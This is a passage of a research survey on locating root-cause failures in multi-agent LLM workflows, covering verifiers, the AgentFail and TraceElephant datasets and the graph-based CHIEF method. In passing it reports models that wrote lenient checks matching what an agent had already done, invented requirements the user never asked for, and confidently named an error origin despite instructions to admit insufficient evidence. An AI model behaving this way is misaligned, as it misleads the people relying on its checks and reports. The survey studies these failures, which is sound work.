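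### Whether the lowest score marks the cause

In the egg run, node 3 correctly computed 5 − 4 = 1 from a bad input, so it isn't clear how a verifier should score it. The criterion "Is the result correct?" could mean correct for the input or correct for the problem, and the judge may detect the bad input because it also receives the original 16 eggs and the three eaten. In the paper's illustration, the later calculations count as unsuccessful because they lacked the right context. If node 3 scored 0.1 and node 2 scored 0.2, the lowest score would be at node 3, even though the error came from an earlier node.

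One remedy is to judge each step only on the information it had. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adopts this rule so that one upstream error doesn't count against every later step. With this rule, node 3 passes and only node 2 fails. The rule also excuses an agent that had enough information to notice the bad input but failed to do so.

Alternatively, a reviewer can follow the edges back from a failed node to one that failed even though all its inputs passed. Here that is node 2, even if node 3 has a lower score. But a reviewer could also find node 2 from a flat log with the same scores, because it is the earliest failed step. The edges help only when an earlier failure lies on an unrelated branch, which is rare in plans of three or four subtasks. Sung and colleagues tested neither rule.

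Tracing backwards fits the findings of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which used AI-assisted annotation to study 95 failed multi-agent runs. Faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had labeled decisive.

### The cost of writing the criteria

Sung's dissertation lists 31 criteria for the nine mathematics agents. It also proposes 19 candidate agents for answering open questions and checking facts, including Brainstorm, Merge and Suggest, for which a correct output is much harder to define. The GSM8K labels alone took 5,925 human judgments, and each subtask needs a GPT-4o judge and five repeated runs to compute its features.

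Experts have sometimes already done part of this work. For example, *GLEAN* checks the steps of a medical diagnosis against existing clinical guidelines. Other systems derive checks from tool descriptions and policies, or write acceptance criteria after the run.

A language model can also write the criteria, but it may invent requirements. In one example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the model's criteria required ticket information, event links and Spotify addresses that the user never asked for. Models also wrote lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done.

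### Letting the planner write the checks

Dan Zhang, who co-wrote VeriLA, also worked on a follow-up called VeriMAP, in which the planner writes the checks for each node along with its instructions. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check: short Python tests and criteria for a language model to apply. A node must pass all of its checks. After three failed attempts, VeriMAP writes a new plan and starts again, for up to five rounds by default.

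The researchers compared VeriMAP with a generic verifier based partly on VeriLA's setup. The generic verifier uses a language model to judge each output against the node's instruction. It has no human-written criteria or trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't test VeriLA itself. In both systems, GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried them out. The table gives percentages.

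| Dataset | Generic: correct | Generic: wrong but passed | Generic: right but failed | VeriMAP: correct | VeriMAP: wrong but passed | VeriMAP: right but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (news questions) | 77.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 78.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 93.9 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
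| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.0 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 29.0 | 65.4 | 1.4 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

On the harder programs, the generic verifier's correct answers and false passes add up to 100%, which suggests that the percentages are shares of all tasks and that the verifier passed every wrong program. VeriMAP rejected more than half of its wrong programs in this group, but it also rejected many correct ones. This might be expected, since one failed check is enough to reject a program and a task has about 14 Python checks.

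If the figures are shares of all tasks, VeriMAP's checks passed every wrong answer that remained on GSM8K and about 94% of those on the competition problems. Someone debugging such an answer would see a graph in which every node had passed its checks. These high rates are partly a selection effect, because VeriMAP retries until the checks pass, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones they can't detect.

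A competition problem shows how an edge can help a check. The task is to find a value of $x$ that never solves the equation $(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. Step 1 rearranges the equation to give $a$ as a fraction, and step 2 finds that the denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. But the numerator is also zero at $x = -2$, so $-2$ solves the equation for every $a$, and only 2 is a valid answer. Step 2 passed its check in both systems.

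VeriMAP caught the error at step 3, where an edge from step 1 supplied the necessary context and a Python test tried both values in the original equation. The generic verifier had neither the edge nor the test, so the example can't separate their effects. Step 2 had introduced the error, but the check failed at step 3, the symptom step. VeriMAP corrected the answer there and left step 2 unchanged.

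### Faults in the plan itself

If the planner had left out the baking subtask, much as ROMA's Planner might have left out "this season", the remaining agents would arrive at 13 × $2 = $26. A verifier that judges each output against its instruction would pass every output. VeriLA's experiments provide little evidence about such faults because the researchers had removed the invalid plans.

VeriMAP's experiments suggest that planning can lower accuracy considerably. GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the GSM8K problems by itself, but only 57.2% when it carried out GPT-4.1's plans without any checks. The agents carrying out a plan don't receive the original problem, so they can't detect what the plan leaves out. Some of the loss may come from the handovers between agents rather than the plans.

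Plan faults aren't always confined to a single node either. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) examined faulty plans written by language models and found that the faults were mostly wrong edges and mismatched inputs and outputs, often with several in the same plan. Revising the whole plan worked better than repairing a selected part.

Per-step checks can still catch most faults. In 18 runs of MarkovSim, an agent system for long computer simulations, they caught 117 faults, or 87% of the total, before later steps could build on them. *MarkovSim* (2026) reports that the remaining faults included steps whose plans had missed a later requirement, and operations that were sound individually but conflicted with each other. Both failed runs involved a fault that had passed its own step's check.

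A system can also check the plan before running it. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) tested a judge that did this. The judge rejected all five plans it checked, and the system answered those questions without a plan. Rejecting them may have been right, since only one of the pilot's 12 planned runs gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 unplanned ones. Many planned runs failed because four subtasks had to share a limit of 12 steps. In another case, every subtask's answer passed its checks, and the only error was in how the answers fitted together.

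## AgentFail: 307 failures in workflows built from visible nodes

ROMA, GraSP and VeriLA have a language model write a new graph for every task, whereas users of the low-code platforms Dify and Coze draw the graph themselves. They place nodes on a canvas, join them with lines and fill in each node's settings. Every run uses the same graph, so it exists before anything fails. In Dify, the graph is a text file in YAML format, as *Chat2Workflow* (2026) describes.

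Apart from the start and end markers, the platforms offer five kinds of node. Model nodes call an LLM or an agent, knowledge nodes search a collection of documents, and control nodes create branches and loops. Code and template nodes run a script or fill in a text template, and tool nodes call outside services. According to Dify's documentation, the record of each run lists the nodes in the order they ran, how long each one took, and the path the data followed.

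A line on the canvas, like an edge in any plan, fixes the order of two nodes but doesn't guarantee that the later one uses the earlier one's output. Dify's announcement of version 1.5.0 describes an investment research assistant in which one node fetches financial reports from a database while another searches the web. A template node merges the two results, and an LLM writes the answer. The answer is poor because the template leaves out the financial reports. The canvas has a line from the database to the template, and the template node runs without an error, so the fault is visible only in the template node's output.

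The canvas had the same lines before version 1.5.0, yet Dify describes debugging then as digging through logs and rerunning whole workflows. The new version saves each node's latest inputs and outputs, shows them in one panel, and lets a developer rerun a single node on the saved data. Dify says this cuts debugging from dozens of minutes to a few, but gives no measurements. If the claim is right, the improvement came from better records, a better display and faster reruns, since the graph hadn't changed.

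### Collecting and labelling the failures

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFail, a dataset of 307 failures. The researchers ran ten workflows, five from each platform, on 1,387 test inputs, some from public benchmarks and some they wrote themselves. These runs produced 293 of the failures. The other 14 came from problems that users had posted publicly, which the researchers reproduced.

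| Task | Platform | Test inputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | Dify | 163 | 23 |
| Repairing programs | Dify | 100 | 62 |
| Answering product questions | both | 200 | 55 |
| Planning travel | both | 360 | 63 |
| Researching a topic in depth | both | 364 | 54 |
| Researching a market | Coze | 100 | 30 |
| Analysing an industry | Coze | 100 | 20 |

A run that crashed counted as a failure. When a run finished, the researchers checked the output against a reference answer or with tests where they could. Travel plans and research reports have no single right answer, so several LLMs judged them by majority vote. Those two tasks supplied 117 of the 307 failures, so more than a third of the dataset depends on LLM judgments.

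Three annotators then looked for the root-cause node in each failed run, using the same definition as Who&When. They worked independently and marked the cases they were unsure of, then settled those by discussion and checked each other's labels. As with Who&When, they judged from the logs and didn't rerun the workflows to confirm their answers. Each record contains the user's request, the log, the workflow with its settings, and the annotators' notes on the failure's location and cause and a suitable repair.

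The labels identify a node but not a step. The two programming workflows contain loops, so a node can run several times, and if it goes wrong on the third of five passes, the label doesn't show which pass failed. Accuracy on AgentFail is therefore not comparable with step-level accuracy on Who&When, where a method must find the exact log entry.

AgentFail's mix of failures may also differ from what users encounter in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared 397 failures described in academic papers with 1,196 reported on GitHub. The academic failures mostly involved planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub failures more often involved tools, APIs and infrastructure. Some of that difference may come from what people choose to report. AgentFail resembles the academic group, since network problems and unavailable services are its smallest category.

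### How far errors travel

The Lisbon example simplifies a case that Ma and colleagues use to introduce their study. A user asks for a travel plan with a time limit and receives one that breaks it. To find out why, the user works backwards through seven node dependencies, comparing what each agent received and produced with what the workflow was supposed to do. The user traces the failure to a planning agent, which overlooked the travel time when it split the request into subtasks. Its prompt didn't include an instruction to respect such constraints. The user fixes the workflow by rewriting the prompt so that the model looks for any limits the request implies.

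The user could follow the lines from node to node, but still had to read the text at each one and decide whether it was right. The case illustrates how difficult the task is, but doesn't compare this search with reading a flat log.

Ma and colleagues measured the distance from the root-cause node to the symptom node as a fraction of the workflow's length. The two were different nodes in 32% of failures, and in over 10% the distance exceeded 40% of the workflow's length. In a ten-node workflow, that would be more than four nodes, which is outside the two-edge range of GraSP's default repairs.

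Model nodes caused over half of the failures, and their errors appeared at a different node about 40% of the time. Errors from control nodes did so 45% of the time. A control node that sends a question down the wrong branch still finishes normally, and the nodes on that branch may also run normally on a question they were not meant to receive.

The same figures imply that in 68% of failures, the node that showed the symptom was also the root cause, so finding the cause didn't require tracing through the graph. That share could be higher in everyday use if tool and network faults are more common there, as the GitHub reports suggest, because such faults often raise an error where they occur. Tracing matters for the remaining third, especially when the root cause is far from the symptom.

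### Shortlisting nodes and rerunning them

Ma and colleagues built an automatic attribution method. It first analyses the log and the workflow's settings to pick a few suspicious nodes. For each one, a component called the Oracle Generator then produces a corrected output, and the workflow runs again with that output in place of the original. The method attributes the failure to the earliest node whose correction makes the run succeed.

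The version without reruns identified the same node as the annotators in 46.3% of failures, and the full method did so in 65.8%. Out of 307, that is roughly 142 and 202 failures respectively. Ma and colleagues suggest that without a rerun, a model tends to attribute the failure to nodes close to where the error appears.

That can't be the whole explanation, since always blaming the symptom node would have been right in 68% of cases, slightly more often than the full method. The version without reruns must have failed to blame the symptom node in at least about 22% of all failures (68 − 46.3) where it was the right answer. The paper doesn't test this rule, which requires identifying the symptom node. That is easy when a node crashes but harder when a finished travel plan turns out to be bad.

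The rerun stage can't find a node that the first stage left off the shortlist, and it may identify a sound node as the cause if the corrected output compensates for a later fault. Suppose the Lisbon brief had included the six-hour limit and the only mistake was the scheduler's, at step 17. If the generator rewrote the brief to ask for two sights instead of four, the plan could still be short enough to succeed, and the method would name step 2 because it came first. Some runs may also succeed the second time by luck. Rerunning each workflow with its original outputs would show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such control.

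Developers on Dify can do a version of this check by hand. According to Dify's documentation, after running nodes one at a time, they can edit a saved output and run a later node on the edited value without repeating the earlier ones. In the investment example, a developer could paste the missing financial reports into the template's output and see whether the LLM's answer improves. This requires a record of which node supplies which value, so the graph is useful here even if it didn't help identify the suspect node.

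### What a known location is worth

Two further experiments tested how much knowing the fault's location helps. In the first, a language model had to identify the type of cause. Ma and colleagues had sorted the causes into three groups: faults within one agent, such as a poor prompt or a badly formatted response; faults in the workflow's structure, such as a missing input check or an endless loop; and faults in the platform. Some versions gave the model this list of types, the fault's location, or both.

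In the second experiment, four LLM agents with different roles worked together to repair the workflow. They received the log and the workflow's settings. In some versions, they also received the failure's location, or both its location and its cause. The researchers then reran the repaired workflows on inputs that had previously succeeded, to see whether the repairs had caused new failures.

| Help given | Cause identified | Workflow repaired | New failures |
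|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location | 22.8% | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| List of cause types | 27.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Location and list | 45.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Location and cause | not tested | 66.8% | 2.8% |

Providing the location of the failure more than doubled the repair rate, and adding the cause nearly doubled it again. Both also reduced the rate of new failures. A repair changes the workflow for every future input, so even a low rate of new failures can outweigh the benefit. If the rates apply to each repair separately, an unaided attempt to fix one failure in a workflow that had handled 100 inputs correctly would break about 14 of them, while an attempt with both the location and the cause would break about three. Some of those three might have failed on a second run even without the repair, but the paper doesn't report how often unchanged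 workflows fail when rerun.

Giving the model the location raised its accuracy at identifying the cause by 13 percentage points without the list and 18 points with it. The list may have helped partly by supplying vocabulary, since a model that has never seen the categories might understand a fault but describe it in terms that don't match a label. Some cases are hard to classify even with the list. The travel failure could count as a poor prompt or as improper task decomposition, which are both listed.

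Knowing the cause may help with repair for a similar reason. The researchers' list pairs each cause with repair strategies, such as adding a format check when a response has the wrong format, so the name of the cause may suggest the fix. No version of the repair experiment gave the cause without the location, a setup Ma and colleagues considered unreasonable. The results therefore can't show how much the location adds once the cause is known.

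### Whose locations did the repair agents receive?

How useful these results are to a developer depends on whether the supplied locations came from the annotators or from the automatic method, which was wrong about a third of the time. The paper doesn't specify which. The annotators seem the more likely source, at least for the causes. If the repair agents had received automatically identified causes, at most 45.6% of those would have been right. Since 66.8% of repairs succeeded, at least one failure in five would have been repaired despite a wrong diagnosis.

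If the locations did come from the annotators, a developer who relies on the automatic method should expect less. Suppose that a right location gives the 34.9% repair rate and a wrong one does no harm, leaving the rate at 16.3%. With locations that are right 65.8% of the time, the expected rate is

$$0.658 \times 34.9\% + 0.342 \times 16.3\% \approx 28.5\%,$$

so the gain from the location falls from about 19 points to 12.

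Wrong locations can also make repairs less successful. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which tests whether language models can fix security flaws in real software, the three best models repaired an average of 46.3 flaws without being told which lines were vulnerable. Giving them the correct lines raised the average to 54.3, while giving them imprecise ones lowered it to 42.7.

A much larger study of ordinary code found smaller benefits. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave a coding agent 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Telling the agent the cause of a problem helped more than telling it where to change the code. Using the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, it solved 73.4% without help, 76.2% when told exactly which functions or other code elements to change, 77.8% when told only the cause, and 80.0% when told both.

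These agents can search the code and run tests, and bug reports often contain hints about the location. When Shi and colleagues removed those hints, the unaided rate fell to 68.4%, and the gain from location and cause together grew from 6.6 to 13 points. AgentFail's repair agents started from only 16.3%, which left far more room for improvement. But in *Beyond Localization* (2026), three code-repair systems given perfect locations on a related benchmark still each solved fewer than half of the problems.

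Shi and colleagues also tested locations from six existing automatic methods, including two that search a graph of how the parts of a program are connected. They ran each method with three models, and the repair rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 points to a gain of 0.40. Agents usually inspected the suggested files first, even when all the suggestions were wrong. The share that recovered and found the right file varied from 35% to 96%. A more accurate location therefore helps little if the agent would have found it anyway, and a wrong suggestion can slow the agent down.

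### Does the graph help to find the location?

AgentFail doesn't show whether an explicit graph makes these failures easier to debug, because every condition included the workflow's settings and none withheld the lines between nodes. The repair experiment compares agents that know the failure's location with agents that don't, but an annotator could have found that location by reading a flat log. A fair comparison with and without the lines is still missing for these failures.

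In a follow-up by the same group, *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the AgentFail cases with 136 failures from n8n, another platform for building workflows from visible nodes. Their system, FlowFixer, converts each run into a uniform list of nodes with their inputs, outputs and settings. A language model then writes testable requirements for each node, such as that an itinerary must stay within the budget. FlowFixer rates a node as more likely to be at fault if it violates many requirements and comes early in the workflow, where an error can affect more of the later nodes.

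Using GPT-5.2, FlowFixer found the right node in 84.4% of failures and repaired 71.3% of the workflows. When it worked from the raw logs instead, these fell to 59.8% and 47.0%. But this change removed the uniform format, the testable statements and the explicit dependencies together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

FlowFixer also stores what it learned from earlier failures, and removing that store lowered attribution to 62.5%, almost as large a drop as going back to raw logs caused. The 307 AgentFail cases came from only ten workflows, so a stored lesson may often be about the same workflow that has failed again. Reruns also helped, since attribution fell to 77.7% when FlowFixer couldn't learn from its failed repairs of the current case.

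*AgentEval* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It scores the steps of three production workflows and also tests a version without the dependencies between steps. The dependencies had the greatest effect of any component tested, and they helped more in more complex workflows. The full system identified root causes with 72% accuracy, compared with 81% for people.

One of FlowFixer's cases shows a more specific use of the connections between nodes in repair. A question-answering workflow crashed on badly formatted or very long questions because nothing checked them first. FlowFixer proposed adding a checking node after the start node, but left the question-classifying node connected directly to the start. A check of the connections exposed the mistake before the workflow ran, and the second patch put the checking node between the start and the classifier.

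## TraceElephant: what must be recorded at each step

An edge can show that one step passed information to another, but a reader also needs to know what that information was to find the faulty step. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it was responding to. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs that includes these inputs, and measured how much they help in finding the faulty step.

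Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which Who&When also used. SWE-Agent worked on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified.

### The recorded fields

The researchers collected the runs by placing a relay between each system and its language model. The relay copied every request and response, along with any tool use it could observe, so they didn't have to change the agents.

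| Applies to | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Task | an identifier and the task instruction |
| Whole run | System | the system's name |
| Whole run | Agent configuration | the list of agents, their prompts and their tools |
| Whole run | Architecture | design documents and source code |
| Each step | Position | the step's number and the agent that acted |
| Each step | Input | everything the agent received, usually including the task instruction, earlier messages and context added by the software |
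| Each step | Output | the agent's response |
| Each step | Tool log | the tool's name, arguments, result and status, if the agent used one |

Chen and colleagues call the fields that describe the whole run "metadata". Each run also comes with an environment for running it again. TraceElephant has no field for dependencies, so it is a flat log, though an unusually full one. Its experiments measure the value of fuller logs, not of a graph.

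### One missing input, two suspects

A sample trace in the paper, with one change, shows why inputs matter. A user asks how to plan a three-day trip to Walt Disney World. At step 3, a search agent looks up ticket options. Its message is only "Searching ticket types and pricing", and the results are in the tool log. At step 4, a planner proposes Magic Kingdom on day 1, EPCOT on day 2 and Hollywood Studios on day 3. Suppose the search results had also mentioned that EPCOT would be closed on day 2.

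The outputs and tool logs show that the search found the closure and that the plan ignores it, but a reader also needs the planner's input to tell which step is at fault. Step 4 is at fault if the planner received the search results and overlooked the closure, and step 3 is at fault if the search agent passed on only a message that left them out. In the sample trace, the planner's input is "Theme parks and ticket options have been retrieved", without the results, which points to step 3. A graph might not help here, since it could show the same edge from step 3 to step 4 in both cases.

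Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% (about 39) of the 184 Who&When failures, a developer can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. They reran the original system for one of these failures to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. The estimate depends on their reading of the logs, so another team might reach a different figure.

Language models often name one step as the origin of an error even when the record doesn't contain enough evidence to identify it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated pairs of artificial runs in which the same kind of error entered at different steps, then hid fields until the two records were identical. They instructed the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. When the records kept as many other fields as possible, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single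 origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Prompting the models to rule out alternative origins first helped the two GPT models and Claude, but made no difference to DeepSeek or Qwen.

### What each part of the record adds

Chen and colleagues mainly used an LLM agent for attribution. It can list all the outputs in a run, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. By default, the agent used GPT-4o and received the correct answer to the task, or the test results for SWE-Agent. They then removed parts of the record. The table also includes the all-at-once method from Who&When.

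| Record available | Agent-based: agent | Agent-based: step | All-at-once: agent | All-at-once: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% | 62% | 28% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 51% | 16% |

For the agent-based method, removing the inputs lowered step-level accuracy by 11 points, and removing the metadata lowered it by 7. Removing both lowered it by 13, less than the sum, probably because the two overlap. The task instruction, for example, is in the metadata and usually in the inputs too. Without either, the method may not have had the instruction unless an agent repeated it, so some of the 13-point drop may come from the missing instruction rather than from losing the record of what the agents passed to each other.

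The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain in step-level accuracy:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.17}{0.17} \approx 0.76$$

The absolute gain in step-level accuracy is 13 points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. The gain in agent-level accuracy is almost the same, at 12 points, or 22% in relative terms. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing information harms step-level accuracy more, but the relative gains differ mainly because step-level accuracy starts from a much lower base.

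Even with everything recorded, the agent-based method misidentified the faulty step in 70% of runs. Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step-level accuracy was 52% when the error was in the last third of the run but only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may have no visible effect until something fails much later. Dependency edges should be most useful for connecting such distant steps, but TraceElephant doesn't include them, so it can't be used to test this.

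Fuller records also take longer to read. The step-by-step method, which had the best step-level accuracy on Who&When, reached 16.7% on TraceElephant, compared with 28.1% for all-at-once. The researchers suspect the accumulating inputs became too long for the model to use well. The agent-based method can avoid some of this length by opening only the inputs it needs.

Zhu and Pu gave 218 of the TraceElephant runs to the five newer models named above, which still found the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. Zhu and Pu had cut the middle out of each long request to shorten it to 3,000 characters, which may have removed the relevant text. *ReCast*, which trains a small model on an LLM's internal activations, found the right step in 35.7% of cases on Captain-Agent and 27.0% on Magentic-One.

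### Rerunning from a suspected step

The rerun environment raised the agent-based method's step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it identified the correct step in about seven more runs. Agent-level accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method first proposed up to three suspected steps and described what had gone wrong in each and what the step should have produced. The software replayed the run up to the suspected step and changed that step's input to steer the model away from the mistake. The method then judged whether the next three steps went as expected.

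This procedure stops after three steps, so it doesn't show whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose the limit because correcting one step often can't fix a badly designed system, and because random variation affects longer reruns more. AgentFail's reruns continued to the end of the workflow and raised accuracy by almost 20 points, though the two gains aren't directly comparable.

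### Blaming the step that should have caught the error

TraceElephant also defines the root-cause step differently from Who&When. It looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails} \,\}$$

If an agent makes a mistake that a later verifier is responsible for catching, and the verifier misses it, TraceElephant's annotators blame the verifier.

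Suppose that in the Disney run the planner did receive the news of the closure but still scheduled EPCOT for day 2 in its draft at step 4. At step 5, a verifier that also has the closure in its input replies that the plan is feasible, and the planner sends it to the user at step 6. Under Who&When's definition, the root cause is step 4, because correcting the draft would have made the run succeed and no earlier step was wrong. Under TraceElephant's definition, it is step 5, because failure became inevitable only when the verifier approved the plan.

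Taken literally, the formula would often select an even later step, because a language model can nearly always produce a better next action. For example, the planner could have noticed the closure at step 6. The written rule avoids this because it depends on whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for checking the work.

The definition a developer uses affects what they would fix. Someone who follows the Who&When label would probably rewrite the planner's prompt, while someone who follows the TraceElephant label would improve the verifier, which might then catch other mistakes.

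The way TraceElephant assigns blame may also explain some of the benefit of metadata and inputs in the ablation. To blame the verifier, an attribution method needs evidence that checking was the verifier's job, which the agent configuration can provide, and that the verifier's input included the closure. The paper doesn't report how many of its labels depend on a missed recovery. Scores from methods such as *ReCast* are also harder to interpret, because *ReCast* is designed to find the earliest decisive error and can be scored lower for naming the original mistake.

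*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looked instead for the earliest departure from a correct course that led to the failure. This came before the labelled step in 37 of 88 Who&When runs. It also found that in 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Labels that name an agent can't represent this cause, and a task graph would need a node for the software itself to show where the answer came from.

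### How far experts agree

Three people with experience of debugging multi-agent systems labelled the TraceElephant failures. In the first round, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 would be complete agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. They divided the runs evenly among themselves, but the paper doesn't report how many runs more than one person labelled at first, so it's unclear how many runs the agreement figures are based on.

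Agreement can be higher in a narrower setting. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators identified the earliest decisive error in coding-agent failures, and their agreement was 0.78 on a similar scale. The researchers also tested labels by correcting the labeled step and resuming the run.

Experts seemed to disagree much more in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where three of them could mark as many steps as they liked in each of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. This measure isn't comparable with the agreement scores above, because experts who agree on the main error may still differ over minor ones. But some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have done. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web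 first blames a different step from one who thinks they could have started by writing code. More complete logs wouldn't settle that, so In and colleagues recommend ranking several possible causes by how many experts chose them.

### Graphs with thin nodes

The ablation doesn't show how much it helps to know a system's structure. The metadata it removes describes the architecture but also contains the task instruction, the prompts and the tools, and the absence of any of these could explain the worse results. A clearer test would remove only the description of the architecture.

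Zhu and Pu's artificial runs allow a more direct comparison of edges with contents. When the five models saw only the steps' order, types and statuses and the edges between them, none found the origin of the error in any run. When Zhu and Pu hid the edges but kept the contents, accuracy ranged from 56% to 100%, compared with 40% to 100% for the full record. The comparison favours contents by design, because every error was a wrong reference in one of the content fields hidden in the first test. The results still show that a perfectly accurate graph can be useless for diagnosis if its nodes lack the relevant text. ROMA's database could produce such nodes because it omits the contents of tool responses.

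Evidence from natural failures is less direct. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on TraceElephant, withholding the recorded inputs and the correct answers. One method, CHIEF, rebuilds a causal graph from a log. Using GPT-4o, it found the right step in 14.0% of Captain-Agent's failures and 8.7% of Magentic-One's. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o read the full flat logs all at once, also without the correct answers, and scored 22.4% and 23.1% respectively.

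A complete flat log may therefore be more useful than a graph built from incomplete records. But these were separate experiments, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues had fewer than 50 test runs per system. The method also affects the score. ErrorProbe, in which one component analyses the run and another verifies the diagnosis, scored 27.1% and 28.3% on the same reduced records that CHIEF used.

Recorded inputs could also make the graph more reliable. If news of the closure isn't in the planner's input or tool results, the planner can't have used it, and a program can safely leave out that dependency. This narrows the search without assuming that every step used everything before it.

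## CHIEF and its successors: rebuilding a graph from a flat log

Most pipelines keep only flat logs, so anyone who wants dependency edges for a past failure has to reconstruct them. CHIEF, published in February 2026, uses a language model to rebuild the graph and then searches that graph for the root cause. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on Who&When, whose logs leave out much of what each agent received, so the model has to infer many of the edges.

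### How CHIEF builds and searches its graph

CHIEF starts by dividing the log into subtasks. It retrieves the two questions most similar to the failed task from a bank of 198 with human-written solutions, 165 from GAIA and 33 from AssistantBench. With these as examples, a language model groups the steps into consecutive subtasks, checks the grouping against the log and revises it where the two don't match. The model then summarises each agent's observations, thoughts, actions and results in each subtask.

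CHIEF adds edges at three levels. A subtask edge leads from each subtask to the next, an agent edge joins two agents working on the same subtask, and a step edge records data that one step produced and a later one used. The subtask edges form a chain, so their arrangement adds nothing to the order of events in the log. But CHIEF attaches notes to the subtask and agent edges, each pairing a possible fault with the symptom it would cause downstream. For example, an invented fact in one agent's reasoning would lead to wrong data in the next agent's result.

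The model then writes each subtask's goal, preconditions and acceptance criteria, and the evidence to check. Starting from the last subtask, CHIEF looks for outputs that fail the acceptance criteria. Within the failed subtasks, it looks for agents whose behaviour conflicts with the preconditions or the evidence, then for suspicious steps among those agents' actions.

CHIEF's final stage separates steps that introduced an error from steps that passed one on. If the graph shows an earlier cause for a suspicious step, CHIEF moves back towards it. Where agents looped, it checks whether the planner kept repeating a failed instruction or the executing agent kept ignoring a good one. It also disregards mistakes that a later step repaired.

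### A failed search for a print shop

In one of the paper's examples, a user needs a 24-hour print shop with self-service printing in a certain area. At step 10, the planner sends all three requirements to a web-browsing agent. At step 11, the agent ignores the self-service requirement and returns an unsuitable shop. The planner notices this at step 12 and repeats the requirements, but the agent makes a similar mistake at step 13, and the cycle continues.

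Suppose CHIEF treats these steps as one subtask and writes a criterion that the shop must meet all three requirements. The subtask fails, and CHIEF flags steps 11 and 13 as possible errors but passes the planner's instructions. A step edge from 10 to 11 shows that the browsing agent had received the self-service requirement, so the error started with that agent. The loop check supports this conclusion, because the planner kept trying to correct the mistake. In a contrasting example, the browsing agent reports that version 2 has replaced version 1, but the planner keeps ordering searches about version 1, so CHIEF attributes the error to the planner.

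The paper names the responsible agent in the print-shop run but not the step. Under Who&When's definition, the responsible step should be step 11, the earliest decisive error. But CHIEF's last prompt tells the model to prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible over the earliest deviation. The planner gave the agent another chance at step 12, so under this rule the responsible step could be 13 or later. The rule is closer to TraceElephant's definition than to the one behind the labels Wang and colleagues used for scoring.

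### Results on Who&When

The paper compares CHIEF with several other methods. ECHO summarises the log at several levels of detail and combines the votes of several LLM analysts. FAMAS reruns the task many times and uses the variation between runs to estimate which steps are suspicious. AgenTracer and GraphTracer are small models trained on artificial failures, and GraphTracer's training examples come from graphs of how information passed between steps. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per failure. For the accuracy figures, methods that can use the correct answer received it.

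| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated | Step, generated | Tokens, Magentic-One | Tokens, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 50.00 | 5.17 | 61.11 | 13.49 | 21,581 | 5,833 |
| ECHO | 68.40 | 28.10 | 68.80 | 28.80 | 53,701 | 25,642 |
| FAMAS | 62.07 | 41.38 | 55.56 | 23.81 | 431,620 | 116,660 |
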